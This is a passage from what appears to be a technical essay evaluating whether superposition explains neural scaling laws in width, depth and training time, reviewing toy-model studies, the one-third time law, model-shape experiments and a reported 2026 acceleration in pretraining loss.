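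The comparison is rough, since the coefficient comes from a different model family and "noticeably" is not a precise measurement. The new output layers also worked with internal vectors that the models had learned at full width, but this is what lets the test separate the two possibilities. If those vectors keep most of the benefit of width even when the token rows share 1,000 dimensions, then width must help mainly in the layers that produce the vectors. That would be compatible with superposition of other features inside the network, but difficult to reconcile with an explanation based on overlap between tokens. The same result counts against the softmax bottleneck as the main source of the width term in models wider than about 1,000.

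### Linking overlap to loss

A direct test of the explanation would need to show that tokens with more interference also have more loss. *Emergent phases of superposition* provides a suitable measure for the toy model. Each feature i has a share h_i of the m dimensions, and the shares add up to m. When features far outnumber dimensions, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others is about 1/h_i. Its interference is also proportional to 1/h_i, so a feature with twice the share should receive half the interference.

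Researchers could calculate the same shares from the output layer of a language model, after subtracting the mean row. They could then estimate how much width reduces the loss on each token by comparing a narrow and a wide model from one family on the same text, which would largely cancel the unpredictability of the text. If overlap in the output layer causes the loss, the tokens whose interference falls most should improve most. The comparison would have to be among tokens of similar frequency, because rare tokens are harder to predict for other reasons, and Land and Bartolo found that the position of a token's row is strongly related to how often the token occurs in training.

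An experiment that changed the overlap would be more convincing than a correlation. During training, researchers could confine a random group of tokens to fewer dimensions than the rest and see whether the loss on those tokens rose by the predicted amount. No published study seems to have measured the correlation or run the experiment token by token.

The closest evidence comes from Wu and Papyan's *Linguistic Collapse* (2024). They trained 230 small language models, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and depths from 1 to 12, on simple children's stories. For each token, they averaged the last internal vector over all the contexts in which that token came next. They then subtracted the overall mean from these averages, measured the cosines between them, and compared the cosines with the loss on held-out text. These measurements concern the internal vectors, not the rows of the output layer.

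The average cosine fell as the models grew, to a plateau of about 0.001, but it was only roughly related to the loss. This is weak evidence against the interference account, because positive and negative cosines can cancel in a plain average, whereas the toy model's argument is about their squares. The loss was more closely related to how evenly the averaged vectors spread over a sphere, which Wu and Papyan measured using the logarithms of the distances between them. Logarithms emphasize differences between very close pairs. Squared overlap changes little between cosines of 0.9 and 0.99, although the distance between the vectors is about three times as large at 0.9.

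Both relationships could arise because larger models are better in many ways. To check this, Wu and Papyan trained 21 two-layer models of width 768, changing only the order of the training data. The evenness of the spread still accounted for 49% of the variation in loss (p = 0.0002), and the evenness of the cosines for 22% (p = 0.03). But training that happens to go well could improve both geometry and loss, and a correlation across whole models doesn't show that the tokens with the most interference have the highest loss.

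Two other results from the same models fit the output-layer explanation less well. The cross-entropy derivation assumes that the internal vector points along the row of the correct token, but the averaged vectors did not align with the corresponding rows, and larger models did not consistently come closer. The internal vectors that preceded the same token were, however, much less scattered in larger models. Width reduced this scatter, which was closely related to the loss, more than depth did. Since the layers produce these vectors, part of the benefit of width in these small models probably comes from better computation before the output layer.

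## Other predictions of the superposition account

Liu and colleagues developed the superposition account to explain how steeply loss falls as width increases, so a successful prediction about something else would be stronger evidence for it. The account also has implications for how loss falls during training, which network shape works best, and what happens when width approaches the number of features.

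### Loss during training

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* studies training with a teacher and a student. The teacher multiplies each of 1,024 sparse features by its own constant, and the student learns to reproduce the results. Under superposition, a fixed random matrix compresses the features into fewer dimensions (128, 256 or 512 in the main fits). The student applies a trainable square matrix in that smaller space, expands the output with the same random matrix, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The loss is the squared error.

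Without compression, the student learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency. If frequency falls with rank as 1/i^α, then after time t the student has learned the features up to a rank of about t^(1/α), and the loss comes from the rarer ones. If the teacher's constants fall as 1/i^b, summing over those rarer features gives

L ∝ t^(−(α + 2b − 1)/α)

For α = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is only 0.09. With compression, it was about 1 for every combination of α and b tested. It also stayed near 1 when the compressing matrix was trained instead of fixed.

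The paper argues that random compression mixes common and rare features, so the student learns them all at similar rates. This could explain why the exponent does not depend on the feature frequencies, but not why it is 1, because errors that all shrink at a single rate would fall exponentially rather than as 1/t. The 1/t law appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and the paper calls its origin "mostly elusive". The uncompressed student has neither, so the two students differ in these components as well as in compression. An uncompressed student with both would show how much of the speed-up comes from overlap.

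Language models learn much more slowly than the toy model. Liu and Gore fitted exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 for Pythia, so ten times as much training would reduce the training-related loss by a factor of only 2.0 to 2.3, compared with 10 in the toy model.

### The one-third law

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the smaller exponent to the softmax. Its toy model, a single layer followed by a softmax, learns to match the probabilities of a teacher with the same design. The model's 128 output rows share 32 dimensions and therefore overlap, but it can still match the teacher exactly, so the overlap leaves no permanent error.

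Suppose the student's weights already point in the right directions and only need to grow. Let S be the standard deviation of its scores, and let Δ be the gap between the two highest scores, divided by S. If the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token, and only the top two tokens matter, the student's loss on an input is

ln(1 + e^(−SΔ))

This is small unless Δ is less than about 1/S, so nearly all the loss comes from inputs on which two tokens almost tie. If ρ is the probability density of Δ at zero, averaging over inputs gives

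L ≈ (π²/12) · ρ/S

Gradient descent increases S at a rate proportional to the slope of this loss, which is proportional to 1/S². This makes S³ grow in proportion to the training time τ, defined as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. As a result, S grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). An eightfold increase in τ doubles the scores and halves the loss. Training slows because fewer inputs remain undecided over time, which leaves less error to learn from.

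Liu and colleagues varied the teacher's score scale from about 0.6 to 600. The loss fell almost exponentially when the scale was small, and as a power law with an exponent near 1/3 when it was large. Giving the inputs or the teacher's weights a power-law spectrum did not change the exponent. But when they removed the softmax and trained the scores directly with squared error, the exponent depended on the data again.

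Next-token probabilities seem to be peaked enough for the argument to apply. The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 is an upper bound on their average entropy. For 32,000 independent, normally distributed scores to give an entropy that low, S must be about 6.9, which is above the theoretical boundary of the peaked regime, near 4.6. The training-related losses of Pythia models of different sizes fall on nearly the same curve when plotted against τ. Three OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, had exponents near 1/3 too.

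In Pythia, the scores in the output layer stopped growing while the loss continued to fall, which does not fit the simple derivation. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, therefore studied attention, which also uses a softmax. They proved that near-ties lead to the same 1/S law for a broad class of loss functions, provided that the student's scores are already proportional to the teacher's. A softmax in a middle layer can therefore slow training in the same way as one in the output layer.

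In Pythia-12b, the scores of some attention heads (which each compute one set of attention weights) kept growing late in training, at roughly the predicted rate. Liu and colleagues judged the rate by eye against a reference line rather than fitting the exponent. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model to match a trained model's output scores using squared error, which bypasses the output softmax. The output scores levelled off, but the attention scores kept growing, and the loss had a tail with a slope of about 1/3. This is good evidence that the output softmax is not the only bottleneck, although it comes from one small model and a fit with a free constant.

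Neither version of the one-third law relies on superposition. In the first of the two papers, Liu and colleagues list the superposition theory among those that cannot explain the small time exponent. This doesn't refute the 1/width claim. A language model's loss could include a 1/t part that is hidden by a part that shrinks more slowly. If the two were equal at some point, the 1/t part would make up 18% of their sum after ten times as much training and 4% after a hundred times.

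The mismatch makes it riskier to carry results over from toy models. The 1/t law and the original 1/width law both came from toy models with squared error and a ReLU. With a softmax and peaked targets, the time exponent is about a third as large. The width exponent may stay the same under this change, but the argument for that rests on assumptions that trained models may not meet.

The toy model does resemble language models in how the best size grows with computation. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, the best width grows as computation to the power 0.27. The number of weights in the student's matrix is the square of its width, so the best number of weights grows with an exponent of 0.54, close to Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.5. But this exponent depends only on the ratio between the size and time exponents, so it can be similar in two systems whose individual exponents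 are very different, as they are here.

### The best shape of a network

If the loss has one term proportional to 1/width and another proportional to 1/depth, the best ratio of width to depth is constant, and the best depth grows as N^(1/3), where N is the parameter count. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best depth grows faster than this. Sun, Yang and colleagues trained small byte-level transformers on web text, with 152 shapes and twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 to 50 million. Within each budget, they varied width and depth and adjusted the feed-forward layers to keep the parameter count within 0.5% of the target.

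They then fitted the validation loss with a term for the budget and a penalty for departing from the best depth. The best depth was

5.3 × (N/1,000,000)^0.46

Under this formula, the best depth rises from about 5 layers at 1 million parameters to 32 at 50 million. With an exponent of 1/3, the best depth would reach only about 20 layers. The table shows the shapes with the lowest validation loss at six of the budgets.

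| Parameters | Depth | Width | Width divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 128 | 26 |
| 3 million | 10 | 160 | 16 |
| 5 million | 8 | 236 | 30 |
| 10 million | 20 | 212 | 11 |
| 30 million | 32 | 268 | 8 |
| 50 million | 40 | 332 | 8 |

A ratio of 8 is far from the 64 that Liu and Gore calculated for Chinchilla. They expect the coefficients, and so the best ratio, to depend on the data and architecture. But within a single family the ratio should stay constant, and here it falls as the models grow.

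It is hard to say how strongly this counts against the 1/width and 1/depth terms, because the loss hardly changes near the best shape. With 30 million parameters, all the networks with 16 to 64 layers had validation losses within 0.005 of one another, and most of those shapes had only one training run. The fit also gives every budget equal weight, even though at the two smallest budgets, networks of different shapes trained on different amounts of data. With 0.3 million parameters, for example, the 8-layer networks processed 60 million bytes and the 10-layer network 74 million, which may be why the 8-layer networks had the higher loss.

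Sun and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for width and depth, which was better at picking the best shape for a budget left out of the fit. It gave a width exponent of 0.49 and a depth exponent of 0.27. The fitted floor was zero, which is implausible for text and makes both exponents too small, so 0.49 is not a credible estimate of the width exponent. The ratio between the exponents is more interesting. For additive terms with exponents α_m for width and α_ℓ for depth, the best depth grows as

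N^(α_m/(α_m + 2α_ℓ))

The fitted values give 0.48, close to the 0.46 from the other fit. So loss in these models seems to fall with a larger exponent in width than in depth, whereas the theory predicts equal exponents.

Tiny byte-level models might behave differently for several reasons. They have to assemble letters into words before using them, which may require extra layers. Each attention head in this study compared positions using only four numbers, far fewer than in ordinary language models. Models of every shape used the same base learning rate, although the best rate may depend on depth. Finally, the additive formula should hold only when width and depth are both large. Sun and colleagues say their result does not falsify the N^(1/3) calculation.

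### Gradient overlap

The same study proposes a measure of superposition for the whole network, F, based on how each output score responds to a small change in each input coordinate. For every pair of coordinates, the study multiplies the two responses, sums the products over all output scores, and averages the result over texts. F is the square root of the sum of the squares of these averages. Because each coordinate is also paired with itself, F rises when the network becomes more sensitive overall, even if no responses overlap.

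Across all 152 shapes, the correlation between F and test loss was 0.88. It was at least 0.95 within each budget from 10 to 50 million parameters, but −0.19 at 1 million and −0.06 at 1.6 million. The high values partly reflect very shallow networks, which had both a high loss and a very large F. Among shapes with low loss, F was a weaker predictor. At 30 million parameters, for example, the network with the lowest loss had an F three times as large as the smallest F in that budget.

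These correlations provide little information about interference caused by limited width. At the 30-million budget, F was about 7,300 for the network with one layer and width 1,600, and about 24 for the network with 20 layers and width 344. If F mainly measured features competing for dimensions, it should have been higher in the narrower network. A network can also have a low F without having learned useful features. When Sun and colleagues trained a toy autoencoder on their largest dataset, it did slightly worse than a constant prediction, which has an F of zero because it ignores the input.

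### When width reaches the number of features

If overlap alone causes the width term, the term should vanish once a network has as many dimensions as features, whereas averaging independent errors would keep reducing the loss as width grows. Large language models are far from this limit, but a byte-level model, with a vocabulary of 256, can easily pass it. Sun and colleagues trained networks that did, though not to test this prediction, and the validation loss of their single-layer networks fell from 1.67 to 1.24 as width grew from 264 to 2,000.

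The improvement may not be evidence against overlap between tokens as the main cause of the width term, because it could come largely from the training data, which also grew fiftyfold. A curve through the first and last losses that depends only on the amount of data, with a term that falls as one over the cube root of the number of bytes, passes within 0.06 of all the losses in between. Training byte-level models of different widths with the same depth and data would settle the question and take little compute.

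Even a clear failure at width 256 would rule out only the version of the theory in which tokens are the features. A byte-level model presumably still represents words, grammar and facts, which could far outnumber its dimensions. Liu thinks this is possible, in which case existing models could not reach the limit and the prediction would be testable only on artificial data.

Very skewed feature frequencies should also raise the width exponent. In the toy model, it rises towards 2(α − 1) when α is well above 1.5, so a domain with α = 1.8 should have a width exponent of roughly 1.6 instead of 1. No published study seems to have compared width exponents across domains this skewed. The four datasets in the open-model fit cannot test the prediction, because their token frequencies all have an exponent near 1 and the fit assumes the same width exponent for all four.

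A steeper slope alone would not confirm superposition, because leaving out rare features would also make the slope rise with α, though only to 0.8 at α = 1.8. Researchers would need to know α to tell the two explanations apart, and token counts may not be enough to determine it.

### Increasing superposition deliberately

In the toy model, a network that represents nearly all its features generally has a lower loss than one of the same width that ignores the rare ones, except at very small widths. If the same holds for language models, increasing superposition should reduce their loss at a given width.

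nGPT, a transformer that Loshchilov and colleagues introduced in 2024, may look like a test of this. It keeps its internal vectors and the vectors in its weight matrices, including the token rows, at length 1. This resembles the negative weight decay in the toy model. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT needed several times fewer training steps to match an ordinary transformer.

Fewer steps are evidence that training is faster, but not that the width term is smaller. Fixing the lengths also changes how far each update turns a vector and how large the scores can become, and either change could speed up training whether or not features overlap. Liu and colleagues mention nGPT only as a design that might help with numerical stability. Ordinary language models already seem able to predict nearly all their tokens, so equal row lengths may add little superposition, at least in the output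 layer.

The opposite intervention, increasing weight decay until a model begins to ignore rare tokens, has a similar problem. The superposition account predicts that the loss would rise, but so does the one-third theory, because a model needs large scores to produce peaked probabilities. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how many features the model represents while keeping the scale of the scores constant. They would also have to repeat the comparison at several widths, since anything that improves training could lower the loss at one width.

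### Fixed exponents and the loss record of 2026

Liu and Gore combine the laws for time, width and depth into a broader hypothesis they call neural scaling universality. The term "universality" comes from statistical physics, where systems with different microscopic details can share the same exponents. They propose that current language models similarly share exponents of 1/3 for training time, 1 for width and 1 for depth, and that changes to the data or the architecture alter the coefficients but not these exponents.

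The hypothesis predicts that if developers choose the best model shape and amount of data for each compute budget, the reducible loss falls as computation to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times as much computation. Half of the reducible loss then comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Liu and Gore obtained compute-optimal losses consistent with this exponent from the Chinchilla and Farseer data. They also cite a newer optimizer, Muon, which seems to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much.

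It is less clear what would refute the hypothesis. Liu and Gore allow for other classes with other exponents and acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are unknown. They cite the 1/t law in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* as preliminary evidence of another class. A surprising exponent could therefore count either as a failure of the hypothesis or as the discovery of a new class, unless researchers specify in advance which changes should affect the exponents. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues found a parameter exponent of about 0.5 with a different training method, which could be interpreted either way without such a rule.

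A recent acceleration in pretraining may seem to offer a test of the superposition account. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) includes a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

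A trend over time cannot isolate a width exponent, because successive models can differ in much more than width. Suppose a developer doubles the width from 8,192 to 16,384 and also improves the data and training method, which lowers the width coefficient from 400 to 200. The width term then drops from 0.049 to 0.012. A power law fitted to these two points has an exponent of 2, although the true exponent was 1 throughout. If the width had stayed the same, the loss would still have fallen, and the slope against width would have been undefined.

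The total loss also combines the effects of width, depth and training, so a faster fall could come from any of them. Under the universality hypothesis, coefficients can fall, but exponents can increase only if the new models belong to a different class. Liu speculates that new architectures could eventually make the loss fall as computation to the power −1/2, so that four times as much computation would halve it. A faster decline over calendar time could be an early sign of such a change, or it could result from better data and more computation.

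OpenAI could distinguish these possibilities by training models of several widths with its 2025 methods and again with its 2026 methods, keeping depth and data the same within each series. It could then subtract the part of the loss that does not depend on width and plot the remainder against width on logarithmic axes. Parallel lines would mean that only the coefficient had changed, while different slopes would mean that the width exponent had changed.
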